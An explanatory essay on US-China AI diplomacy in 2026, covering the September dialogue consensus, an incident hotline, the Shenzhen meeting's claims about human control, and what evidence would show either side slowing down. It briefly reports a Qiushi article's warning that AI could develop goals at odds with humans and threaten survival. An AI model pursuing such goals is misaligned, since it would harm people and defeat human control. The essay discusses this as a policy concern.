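Before the US and Chinese governments met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that no one should expect a treaty, but that the two governments should share their fears of losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate its speed. President Xi's state visit later that month achieved less. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports a consensus on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session in November. A White House fact sheet, which Amodei welcomed in a note to his second essay, also recorded a hotline for reporting incidents. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that, on the same day, China's foreign ministry responded politely to Trump's new name for the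 technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) compares what each side said afterwards. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. In its short record of the meeting, China added little detail but said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement on military decisions Bessent described.

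On paper, the two countries have a dialogue, a hotline and a general phrase about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi were more specific, affirming in published statements that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing the two countries announced in 2026 limits how fast either develops AI or lets either inspect the other's work.

Chinese views may be shifting. Thibodeau reports that the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion, published a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be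 "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". It seems to Thibodeau that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

More meetings would be weak evidence that either side has changed its mind, since governments that distrust each other meet all the time. It could be stronger evidence if a government used the hotline to report a serious accident at one of its own laboratories, because it would be admitting a weakness that an ambitious state would rather hide from its rival. The clearest sign from the United States would be an official statement of how large a lead is enough, followed by an actual slowdown once the country had it. From China, it would be an enforced limit on AI self-improvement at companies that are eager to try it.

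If China's best laboratories stopped releasing their models, their researchers stopped publishing, and the state began to claim their chips, American officials would have much better evidence of a rival than they have now. They would then need to check whether any of these changes had begun before the United States started to race.
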